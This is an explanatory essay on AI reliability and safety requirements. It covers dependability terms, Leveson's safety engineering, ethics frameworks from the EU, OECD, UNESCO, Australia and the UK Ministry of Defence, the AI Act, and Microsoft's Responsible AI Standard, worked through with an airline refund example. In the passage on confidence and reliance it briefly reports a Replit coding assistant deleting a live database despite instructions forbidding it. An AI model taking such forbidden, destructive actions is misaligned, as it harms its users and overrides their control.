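# Reliability and Safety Requirements for AI: Technical Soundness, Dependability and User Understanding

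## What reliability, safety and dependability mean

Reliability and safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are the conditions an AI system must meet before people can justifiably depend on it. It should do its task correctly, its mistakes should not cause unacceptable harm, and its users should know enough about its behaviour to use it well. These requirements now appear in ethics principles, contracts and laws. Much of their vocabulary goes back to a committee on fault-tolerant computing that began work in 1980.

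In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on this and bought two tickets. The airline then refused the refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel, a rule stated correctly on a page linked from the chatbot's reply. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about language models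 in particular, but the basic terms still apply to it.

### The dependability taxonomy

The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it carries out the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. Dependability is the ability to deliver service that a user can justifiably trust. Because almost every system fails sometimes, the paper adds a second definition that works as a test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable for each application. Dependability has five attributes.

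| Attribute | Definition | In a refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | A customer who opens the chat at midnight can get a right answer |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The answers stay right from one question to the next |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | No answer leads a customer into ruin |
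| Integrity | Absence of improper changes to the system | Nobody can slip a false fare rule into its source text |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | Staff can correct a wrong answer soon after a complaint |

Air Canada's chatbot was ready when Moffatt needed it, but its service on this point was incorrect. In the taxonomy, a failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Moffatt lost roughly the value of the discount, so this failure was minor.

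Fault, error and failure have separate meanings here, though everyday speech treats them as synonyms. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the service delivered to the user departs from correct service. The cause of Air Canada's wrong answer never became public, but suppose that the text from which an assistant draws its replies still contains a withdrawn refund rule. That rule is a fault, and it lies dormant until someone asks about refunds after travel. When a customer asks, the software copies the rule into a draft reply, and the draft then contains an error. Many errors never lead to a failure, and an automatic check against the current policy might stop this one. If the reply appears on the customer's screen, the service has failed.

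The chain continues outside the software. A system's failure is an external fault for any system that receives its service. Avižienis and colleagues count people as systems, so the wrong reply is an external fault for the customer, who plans around it and buys a ticket.

They judge failure against a system's function, not the written description of that function. A service can fully match its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They admit that this makes failures open to dispute, and that people may recognise a failure only by its consequences.

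Engineers have four means of dealing with faults. Fault prevention keeps them from arising, and fault tolerance avoids failures even when faults are present. Fault removal reduces their number and severity. Fault forecasting estimates how many remain, how many will appear and what they are likely to do. For the refund assistant, a single source for all fare rules would be prevention, and the check of each reply against current policy would be tolerance. Testing and correcting the assistant would be removal. Estimating the number of wrong replies per thousand chats and their likely cost would be forecasting. Prevention, tolerance and removal all make a system better, but Avižienis and colleagues group removal with forecasting because both give people grounds for confidence in the system, which they may lack even when it works well.

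### Why reliability and safety differ

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Leveson (2011) argues that a system can have an accident even if none of its parts fail, and calls the contrary belief one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an event that brings an unplanned and unacceptable loss. This definition of safety is stricter than the absence of catastrophe, and it doesn't include whether the system does its job.

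A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it makes its product as required year after year while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Leveson also uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but the onboard software, following its requirements, treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, and the crash resulted from the interaction between them. The chemical plant is the clearer example of a reliable but unsafe system, because in the lander only the components were reliable, and the craft as a whole did not do its job. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues would say that the software failed because of a fault in its specification, whereas Leveson would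 say that it did not fail. They differ mostly over the meaning of "failure", since both accounts trace the crash to what the designers had asked for.

A system can also be safe but unreliable if it often fails at its task without harming anyone. An assistant that passed every doubtful refund question to staff might leave half its customers without an automatic answer but mislead none of them. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its failures leave it in a safe state. People can be safe but unreliable too, or the reverse. Leveson cites operators who prevented an accident by ignoring a prescribed procedure, and the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who followed their training but still had an accident.

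Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and causes more damage. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

She claims more broadly that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisations around them. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light there, so he could only assume that someone had shut them. Other people had designed the ship and the harbour, managed the cargo and set the timetable, each deciding sensibly on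 the information they had. Inspecting any single part would not have revealed the danger. The captain relied on the doors, much as Moffatt relied on the chatbot, because he had no sign that anything was wrong.

### Robustness, operating range and distribution shift

Reliability always refers to stated conditions. Leveson observes that if a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. A system's operating range, which engineers also call its operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work and in which its developers have tested it.

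The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive it treats as its main policy framework for adopting AI, requires project teams to define this range and tell operators and risk owners what it is. The range may be limited by place, time or function. According to the directive, nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its range or guarantee that it will be free of errors within it. When the ministry buys a civilian robot, its staff must identify how military conditions differ from those the maker had in mind, then test for any loss of performance.

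Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when inputs or surroundings differ from those expected, but people disagree about what is acceptable. The Ministry of Defence asks for an appropriate response to inputs outside the intended design, which could presumably be a refusal or a safe stop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for agents, here meaning language-model systems that take actions such as editing code or managing a database. It calls for comparable performance when a tool breaks down, the format of data changes harmlessly, or an instruction is reworded. For example, a request to cancel a subscription and a request to end a plan should have the same result. An agent that declined every oddly worded request would not meet this standard, though it might meet the ministry's.

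A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. It can happen even when all use stays within the operating range. Suppose an airline approves its assistant for questions about domestic refunds and tests it on a year of ordinary chats. A storm then grounds hundreds of flights. Every question still concerns a domestic refund, but most now concern cancellations by the airline, which were rare in the test data, so the old error rate may no longer hold. The tests lacked what Avižienis and colleagues called coverage, the degree to which the situations in which people analyse a system represent those it will face in use. They warned that checking coverage precisely takes more knowledge of the system's future use than anyone usually has. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires monitoring of both the system's surroundings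 and its performance after release.

### What machine learning changes

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, developers choose the data and the training method, and training produces the model's behaviour. Nobody writes the rule a model uses to distinguish refundable tickets from non-refundable ones, so if the model gets one wrong, a reviewer may find no line of code to correct.

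Nobody can write a complete specification either, for much the same reason that people use AI in the first place. The Ministry of Defence sees the strength of AI in settings where the possible inputs are too many and too complex for conventional software. If somebody could list the right output for each input, a conventional program would do. This complicates assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system is fit for use. According to the directive, requirements are imprecise and hard to trace through to the finished system, and the system's behaviour in a particular case may be unpredictable. The directive says that in some applications the resulting risk is too great and teams must not adopt AI. In others, some wrong outputs are tolerable if the overall outcome stays acceptable. Reliable AI in this sense keeps within agreed limits of performance, but its individual outputs need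 not be predictable. Without a full specification, people also have to judge many failures against the system's function, and Avižienis and colleagues expected disputes over such judgements.

Outputs may also vary between runs. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so the same question under the same conditions can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Older software could also behave inconsistently because of what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive faults, which depend on rare combinations of circumstances and are hard to reproduce. In a language model, the variation is part of normal operation. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency, which means giving the same result when the same task is run again, as separate from accuracy. An agent that fails on the same tenth of its tasks every time has the same success rate as one that fails on a random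 tenth, but users can learn to work around failures only if they recur on the same tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models and two sets of test tasks. They treat safety as one dimension of reliability and use it to mean only that failures have limited severity, which is narrower than Leveson's sense. They exclude safety from their overall score because, they say, an average would hide rare disasters.

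Updating a model to fix one error can introduce others. This can happen in any software, which is why engineers repeat old tests after a repair, but the side effects are harder to confine in a learned model because retraining adjusts numbers on which many behaviours depend. For example, training on new examples about storm cancellations could change a model's answers about bereavement fares. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after an update, and warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it had learned before. After an update, users may also no longer know where the model goes wrong, even if they had learned this from experience with the old version.

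### Confidence and reliance

The Ministry of Defence's directive explains dependability as "how much the user can rely on the safe, secure and correct operation" of a system in a given context. The context includes the task, the surroundings, the constraints on the system and people's role in its work. Confidence in the system must be proportionate to how much people rely on it, and risk owners must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence supports that confidence. The directive does not provide a scale for measuring dependability.

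So a system has no single level of dependability. The same refund assistant may be good enough for a customer who is idly comparing fares but not for one who is about to spend some $1,600 based on its answer. It can also become less dependable, even if the software doesn't change, when staff stop checking its replies. Avižienis and colleagues reason similarly about any system that depends on another. If the other system isn't dependable enough, the options are to improve it, depend on it less, or add a way to tolerate its failures. They define trust as accepted dependence, and note that people may accept it without thinking, or even unwillingly when they have no alternative.

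The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record an argument by Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that software that helps armed forces choose targets leads to harm only if a person accepts a false output as true and acts on it. Efforts to reduce the risk from systems that only give advice must therefore address whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. The argument does not apply to agents that act by themselves. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Someone had relied on the assistant earlier by giving it access, but nobody had to believe a false statement for the deletion to happen.

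Including the user in the definition does not make the user to blame for the fault. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another, and that Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate.

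## How ethics frameworks make reliability and safety an obligation

Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot's answers accurate. Such a legal duty usually comes to light after someone has lost money or been injured. Since the late 2010s, governments and international bodies have also written ethics frameworks for AI, lists of principles they want organisations to follow from the first design onwards, whether or not anyone sues. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, and most include a principle about reliability, safety or both, but they differ on what it covers.

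The wording varies across five frameworks. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from a group of 52 experts that the Commission set up in 2018. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first agreement between governments on AI principles. Ministers from the OECD's 38 mostly wealthy member countries revised it in May 2024. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has wider backing, since all 193 member states of the United Nations' education, science and culture agency adopted it in 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) contains eight voluntary principles for businesses and public bodies, including "reliability and safety". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious,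 Safe, Responsible* (2022) contains five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

| Framework | Who owes the duty, and to whom | What counts as failure | Where understanding stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, to people and society | The system does not behave as intended, or it causes unacceptable harm | Beside safety, under transparency |
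| OECD | Everyone with an active role in the system's life, to all whom it affects | The system does not function appropriately, or it poses an unreasonable risk | Beside safety, under transparency |
| UNESCO | States and "AI actors", including end users, to people and ecosystems | The system causes unwanted harm or is open to attack | Beside safety, under transparency and public education |
| Australian Government | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI, to people, communities and the environment | The system departs from its intended purpose, or it poses an unreasonable safety risk | Beside safety, under transparency |
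| UK Ministry of Defence | The ministry and its suppliers, to personnel, civilians and the targets of military action | The system performs outside acceptable limits, or nobody can show that it stays within them | A principle of its own, to which the reliability principle refers |

### Who owes what to whom

The OECD places the duty on "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in a system's lifecycle, each according to that role. Others whom the system affects are stakeholders. UNESCO also uses the term "AI actors" but includes end users. Under UNESCO's definition, a passenger who types a question into an airline's chatbot has a small share of the responsibility, while under the OECD's, the passenger is more naturally seen as someone to whom the airline owes the duty.

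The Australian Government wants organisations to identify clearly who must keep a system robust and safe, but lets them choose who that is. The UK Ministry of Defence is stricter and forbids any deployment without clear lines of responsibility. The official who takes on the risk, called the duty holder, should refuse it unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control. The ministry's principles also require staff to treat the people it intends to attack with respect. A weapon that works reliably harms people by design, so the ministry can't define safety as the absence of harm. Instead, it asks staff to reduce harms that existing law and ethics don't already accept.

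### What counts as failure

UNESCO defines safety risks as unwanted harms, and its safety principle does not address whether a system does its task. Its closest requirement, in a different principle, is that an AI method must suit its aim and rest on rigorous scientific foundations. The other four frameworks cover performance as well as harm. An assistant that passed every doubtful refund question to staff would satisfy UNESCO's safety principle but might breach Australia's, which requires systems to "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose".

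The Australian test requires a recorded purpose, so the Australian Government's *Implementing Australia’s AI Ethics Principles in government* tells public bodies to define and document what each use of AI is for. The purpose may itself be badly chosen, as the requirements for the Mars Polar Lander's software were. To guard against this, the European experts require systems to behave as intended while also "preventing unacceptable harm", as quoted in PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, part of a guide to data protection. The requirement still applies when the system's surroundings change or when people or machines try to make it fail.

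The OECD's Principle 1.4 covers normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, so a developer can't excuse a failure merely by showing that the user misused the system. Since 2024 it has also called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. An organisation without any such mechanism falls short of the principle even if nothing has gone wrong. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers to existing consumer-protection law for the meaning of "unreasonable" risk, instead of defining it, and leaves governments to decide how far that law applies to AI.

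The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires systems to be "demonstrably" reliable, so even a system that has worked perfectly so far would breach its reliability principle without evidence that it will continue to do so. Under the policy, a system fails when it performs outside "acceptable performance parameters", which staff must review and retest as the system learns or moves to a new setting. The policy gives no figures for these parameters, since one set of limits could hardly suit both a payroll tool and a missile defence system.

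### The place of understanding

All five organisations want people to understand AI systems, but none makes this part of the definition of safety. The European experts and the OECD put information about a system's capabilities and limitations under transparency. UNESCO adds a principle on public education, so that people can make informed decisions about using AI. The summary of Australia's transparency principle covers only whether people can tell that AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them. The longer version adds that users should know what the system is doing and why, and that accident investigators need information.

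This separation means that a company could give safety to its engineers and transparency to its lawyers, and both could finish their work without anyone telling the operator which inputs cause trouble. Similarly, a general notice about how the ship worked would not have told the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* that the bow doors were open. The OECD does say that its principles are complementary and form a whole, but UNESCO observes that organisations may have to balance transparency against safety and security, for instance where disclosure would help an attacker. That warning is sensible, but it could mislead readers into thinking that informing users always conflicts with safety.

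Of these frameworks, the Ministry of Defence's connects reliability and user understanding most closely. The ministry's personnel may need to know a system's purpose, where it operates, when not to use it and how it may fail. The reliability principle refers back to this requirement because users need to know a system's performance and limits before they can reasonably trust it. The ministry accepts that some models are hard to explain fully, provided that someone can audit either the system or its outputs.

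Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre published *Guidance for AI adoption* in 2025, which the government describes as an evolution of its 2019 AI ethics principles. The guidance says that explaining a system's capabilities and limitations can prevent people from relying on it too much or misusing it. The centre also wants anyone who oversees AI to know where it can fail and when to step in.

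### Moral grounds for the duty

The most obvious reason to make reliability and safety an obligation is to prevent harm. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), an early version of the European text, warned that even with good intentions "the lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". On this view, a well-meaning team that releases a badly tested system has done something wrong. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for British public bodies, traces the vocabulary of AI ethics mainly to human rights and to bioethics, in which protecting people from harm is a central principle. Leslie also counts wasted public money among the harms of unreliable systems. A benefits office that buys a useless model has less money for its claimants, even if the model injures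 no one.

Fairness is another reason to require reliability and safety, because the people who bear a risk have often had no part in choosing it. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre describes a biased system for shortlisting job applicants that could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone noticed. The employer chooses the tool and gains from its speed, while the applicants are harmed by its errors and may not know that software read their applications. In its draft, the expert group asks for particular attention to such unequal relationships, including those between employers and employees and between businesses and consumers. This supports a stricter duty than a simple comparison of benefits and harms, which may favour a tool that saves the employer more money than it costs the applicants, even though the people wrongly rejected receive none of the saving.

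Honesty matters because an organisation that offers a system invites people to depend on it. The expert group's draft calls for clear and early information about capabilities and limitations, so that people can form realistic expectations. The Australian Government treats honesty partly as a matter of personal autonomy, and its list of actions that threaten autonomy includes deception and a mismatch between a system's disclosed purpose and what it really does. Honesty doesn't require a system to work well. A supplier that warned every buyer of a 20% error rate would be honest, and each buyer could then decide whether to accept it. But the warning wouldn't help a job applicant who had never dealt with the supplier, so the duty to that applicant must rest on fairness or the prevention of harm.

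The frameworks also appeal to trust. UNESCO holds that people should have "good reason to trust" AI, and the Ministry of Defence writes of "justified trust". Both phrases imply that trust should rest on evidence. Elsewhere, the frameworks present trust as a way to get people to use AI. The OECD's preamble expresses hope that trustworthiness will become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", and the expert group's draft warns that consumers may hold back without it. A company that wanted only more customers could win their trust by advertising, but to justify that trust it would have to show that its system works, which is more expensive and may reveal faults.

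### Whether principles bind anyone

Safety is a common theme in AI ethics frameworks. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent sets of principles and found safety and security in 81% of them, less often than fairness, privacy, accountability or transparency. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein et al., 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries and stressed how those from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations differed. Although published later, it covers documents only up to the middle of 2019, so it does not show whether the theme has spread since.

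Such counts can exaggerate agreement. In a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) found apparent agreement that AI should be ethical, but continuing debate about what this means and which requirements and technical standards are needed to achieve it. UNESCO and the Australian Government would both count as supporters of safety in a survey, although only the Australian principle requires a system to work as intended.

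In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt criticizes the comparison between AI ethics and medical ethics, which supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can discipline them or end their careers. AI developers mostly lack all of these. An engineer who thinks a model isn't ready may owe loyalty to an employer who wants to release it, and has no licence to lose by giving in. If Mittelstadt is right, agreement on principles is easy to reach because it leaves such conflicts of interest unresolved.

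In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Hagendorff reviewed 22 guidelines and objected that they usually have no means of enforcement, so breaking them has few consequences. Hagendorff cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues (2018), who gave ethical decisions about software to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Showing some of them a professional code of ethics made no significant difference to their answers. The experiment tested hypothetical choices and a general code for computing, so it is only indirect evidence about AI principles, but it counts against the idea that reading a list of principles is enough to change how engineers behave.

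Evidence from public bodies partly supports the critics. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), based on interviews with researchers and engineers at Australia's national science agency, describes a gap between high-level principles and techniques that developers can easily adopt. The Ministry of Defence has an ethics panel to scrutinise its approach, but the panel only advises. According to the ministry, the panel had not helped make the department's policy on AI safety by the time the five principles appeared.

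Defenders reply that principles lead to binding rules later. In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD argues that governments can adapt a non-binding text to their own laws and circumstances, and reports that 47 jurisdictions have endorsed its principles. It also points out that legislators have borrowed its definitions. *OECD updates AI principles*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the European Union's AI Act includes the OECD's definition of "AI system". But a definition only helps determine which products a law covers, and does not oblige anyone to make them safe. A better test of the defenders' claim is whether a duty of reliability passed from a set of principles into law.

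### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

The European experts published their draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final guidelines in April 2019. They divided technical robustness and safety into resilience to attack, a fallback plan with general safety, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. The guidelines were not binding, and the draft promised a way for organisations to sign up to them voluntarily.

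The guidelines came with a list of questions that organisations could use to check their own systems. Organisations tested the list from June to December 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020. By then the Commission was considering legislation, and its white paper of February 2020 had proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI, including robustness and accuracy. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote that the minimum requirements derived from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. The Act became law in 2024, and its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven requirements as non-binding principles.

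The Act keeps much of the guidelines' content. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently, and it mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. Reproducibility did not become a separate requirement. The Act's scope is also narrower. The guidelines addressed everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, though the draft had already noted that recommending songs is less sensitive than recommending a critical medical treatment. The Act makes such differences into legal categories and applies the robustness requirement only to high-risk systems.

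This is good evidence for the reply, because the Commission named the guidelines as its source. It also supports Mittelstadt to some extent. The guidelines supplied much of the duty's content, but the means of enforcing it came mostly from European product-safety law. That law requires makers to show that goods such as machinery and medical devices meet set requirements before sale. The principles became enforceable once a legislature joined them to this existing system of checks and penalties. The Act did not make AI engineering a profession or give engineers a duty to put users before employers.

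The Australian Government turned its eight AI ethics principles into a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" in 2024, and the National Artificial Intelligence Centre condensed those into six practices in October 2025. The advice became more practical but remained voluntary. For example, organisations should now ask suppliers for proof of testing and make sure that critical work can continue if the AI fails. Government agencies face more specific demands. *Reliability and safety*, a set of assurance questions from the Australian Government, requires them to explain why the data behind a system suits its use.

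The Ministry of Defence could give its own staff orders without a new law. Its 2024 directive turned the five principles into instructions, using "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This allows some delay, but it still binds teams more than voluntary guidance can bind a private company.

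### Reliance without trust

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objects to the word "trustworthy" in the European guidelines and argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. It compares three accounts of trust. In the account Ryan calls rational, trusting something means expecting, on good grounds, that it will perform. In the affective account, the person also expects goodwill from the other party. In the normative account, the person expects the other party to do what it ought to do and holds it responsible if it does not. AI, like an alarm clock, has no goodwill and cannot answer for its conduct, so it cannot betray anyone when it fails. Only the rational account therefore fits AI, and Ryan considers that account to describe reliance rather than trust.

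Part of the disagreement is about words. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and in that sense people trust machines every day. Calling it reliance would not lower the standard a machine has to meet, since anyone who depends on it still needs it to work. Ryan's distinction between trust and reliance matters more for who has to answer for a failure. Air Canada in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. UNESCO likewise holds that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. The expert group's draft had also distinguished trust in the technology from trust in the rules that govern it and in the businesses behind it, a distinction that the phrase "trustworthy AI" tends to obscure.

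If Ryan is right, a buyer needs test results and error rates to judge whether a system deserves reliance, and evidence of its maker's conduct to judge whether the maker deserves trust. Such conduct includes disclosing known faults, repairing them and compensating people for losses. The buyer needs both kinds of evidence because an honest company may sell a poor model, and a company with an accurate model may conceal where it fails. The Ministry of Defence writes that personnel can build trust in AI systems by understanding their performance and limits. Ryan would call this well-informed reliance, and would reserve trust for the engineers who set those limits and the duty holder who accepted the risk.

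## What technical soundness requires before release

An AI system is technically sound if it has a defined purpose, suitable data and design, and valid evidence that it stays within its stated error limits. Test results and error rates can justify relying on the system only if someone has first written down what it must do, in which conditions, and how often it may fail. The ethics frameworks leave each organisation to set those limits, so a company that builds AI needs rules that define "reliable and safe" in terms its engineers can test.

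Microsoft (2022) set out such rules for its own product teams in the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard*. Although the company has since replaced it, this version still shows each step between a principle and a test. Microsoft explained at the launch that it had broken each principle into goals, and each goal into steps that teams must take. Reliability and safety became three goals, RS1 to RS3, which covered all the company's AI systems. The text contains no error rates, so teams had to set their own for each product.

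### From a principle to error limits

Suppose an airline wants software to read the death certificates that customers upload when they claim bereavement fares. The software compares the name and date on the certificate with the claim, then accepts or rejects the claim. Under a goal called "fit for purpose", Microsoft required teams to document how each intended use would solve the problem, and how well a model's inputs and outputs represent what they are meant to. This would reveal a problem with the airline's plan. A certificate may not show how the customer was related to the person who died, so even software that reads it perfectly may not be able to determine whether the customer qualifies.

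RS1 then called for a definition of reliable and safe behaviour and an acceptable overall error rate. A single rate would be a poor guide. If 9,500 of every 10,000 claims come with a valid certificate and 500 do not, software that accepted every claim without reading anything would be wrong only 5% of the time. The airline therefore needs one limit for false positives (accepting a claim that the certificate does not support) and another for false negatives (rejecting a claim that the certificate does support). It might allow false positives on 4% of unsupported claims and false negatives on 2% of supported ones. At those limits, the software would wrongly accept 20 claims in 10,000 and wrongly reject 190. False negatives hurt customers, who did not choose the software. Their limit is the lower percentage, but it permits far more errors because most claims are valid.

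Next, the team had to list the operating factors, the features of the input, use and surroundings that affect whether the system works. Microsoft's examples include background noise for speech recognition and image resolution for facial recognition. The team then set an acceptable range for each factor and an error rate for the system within those ranges. The airline's version, with invented figures, might look like this.

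| Operating factor | Acceptable range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Image resolution | 200 to 600 dots per inch | The customer must upload a new scan |
| Tilt of the page | Up to 10 degrees either way | The customer must upload a new scan |
| Handwriting | Up to 25% of the entries | A member of staff reads the certificate |

| Error | Limit within all three ranges |
|---|---|
| False positives | 4% of unsupported claims |
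| False negatives | 2% of supported claims |

A range is of little use if nobody can tell when an input falls outside it. Software can easily measure resolution and tilt, but it has to recognise handwriting before it can count handwritten entries, so that check needs its own test.

Microsoft recommended interviewing customers to learn which factors matter and how much they vary. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes calculating the operating range solely from data. With a fixed calibration procedure, the same data always give the same bounded range, so a team has less room to set the range where its product happens to do well. But data can only reflect conditions that somebody recorded. If the airline's archive held only office scans, the calculated range would leave out phone photographs, however many customers send them.

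RS1 told teams to identify uses that need tighter limits. If a life insurer bought the same software to release payments automatically, one false positive might cost it a hundred times as much as a wrongly discounted fare, so a 4% limit would be far too lenient.

The team also had to check that its training and test data covered the intended uses and a suitable range of settings for each factor. It then wrote an evaluation plan, including the test environment, and carried it out. Suppose the airline tests 2,000 valid certificates. The software wrongly rejects 17 of the 1,700 with at most a tenth of their entries handwritten, and 21 of the 300 with more handwriting. The overall rate is 1.9%, just inside the limit, but the rate for the 300 is 7%. If a new route caused a distribution shift, so that half of all certificates had more than a tenth of their entries handwritten, the overall rate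 would rise to 4%.

As worded, RS1 allows a team to report only the average over the whole range. Microsoft did require separate performance figures for demographic groups, under a fairness goal. The airline would be wise to report performance on handwriting separately too, particularly if some countries still fill in certificates by hand.

When a system failed within its stated ranges, RS1 required the team to work on the problem. If the system still could not meet its criteria, the team had to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. The airline could train the software on more handwriting, or lower the handwriting limit to 10% and pass the rest to staff. The second option would make the airline's claim about the software true without improving the software. Microsoft also had to give buyers of a system the test results and a list of unsupported uses.

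A system can meet all these limits and still be unsafe, like Leveson's chemical plant. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. Safety engineers start from a hazard, estimate its severity and likelihood, and derive a requirement that reduces them. For example, a self-driving car may have a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement would forbid it from crossing a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

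For the airline, one hazard is that the software rejects a bereaved customer's claim without anyone on staff reviewing it. A suitable safety requirement would be that only staff may reject a claim. Setting an error limit would not by itself lead a team to this rule, and RS1 made the rule easy to overlook by putting "reliable and safe behavior" into one definition. Microsoft partly made up for this with a separate impact assessment, which required teams to consider the effects on people before development began.

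### Planning for failure and testing understanding

RS2 required the team to design out each predictable failure that was likely to harm somebody, if possible. Otherwise, the team had to build a fallback (a simpler or human-run procedure that takes over) and record how long it would take to start. The people overseeing the system needed training in how to respond. For unpredicted failures, the team had to state how long it would take to return every copy of the system to an earlier version, switch off a feature, or release a corrected model. Stating specific times, rather than promising to respond promptly, makes these plans testable in a drill.

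RS3 covered the period after release. Teams had to list their monitoring methods, give customers and the public ways to report problems, and write procedures for reproducing failures. When they learned of a new use or operating condition, they had to decide whether the system could support it already, only after more work, or not at all. A supported use needed a new evaluation. If evidence showed that a system was unfit for an existing use, the team had to either stop advertising that use and warn current customers, fix the shortcoming, or discontinue the system.

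Three further goals concerned what people must be able to understand:

- T1 applied to systems that inform decisions by or about people. Both the decision-makers and the people they decide about had to be able to understand the intended uses and interpret the system's behaviour.
- T2 required documentation for people who choose a system or build it into another one. It had to cover capabilities, limitations, suitable operating conditions, and how far the test results apply to other uses.
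- A5 applied to the people who oversee a system. They also had to know when and how to override or interrupt it.

T1 and A5 also required designs that keep people aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Under A5, Microsoft required teams to measure this understanding by testing whether overseers could do their job in realistic conditions, using a version of the system close to release. The airline could give its claims staff a batch of certificates, some of them misread by the software, and count how many errors they caught. In its list of the research behind the Standard, Microsoft credits a 2019 paper on human-AI interaction with showing that reliability and transparency can be built into the interface, "not only in documentation". The claims screen might show the relevant part of the certificate beside the software's reading, so that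 staff can compare them without opening another file.

Failing such a test had milder consequences than under RS1. If staff missed too many misreadings, the team had to agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the problem until it could be fixed. The text did not explicitly require the team to delay the release or narrow the intended uses in the meantime.

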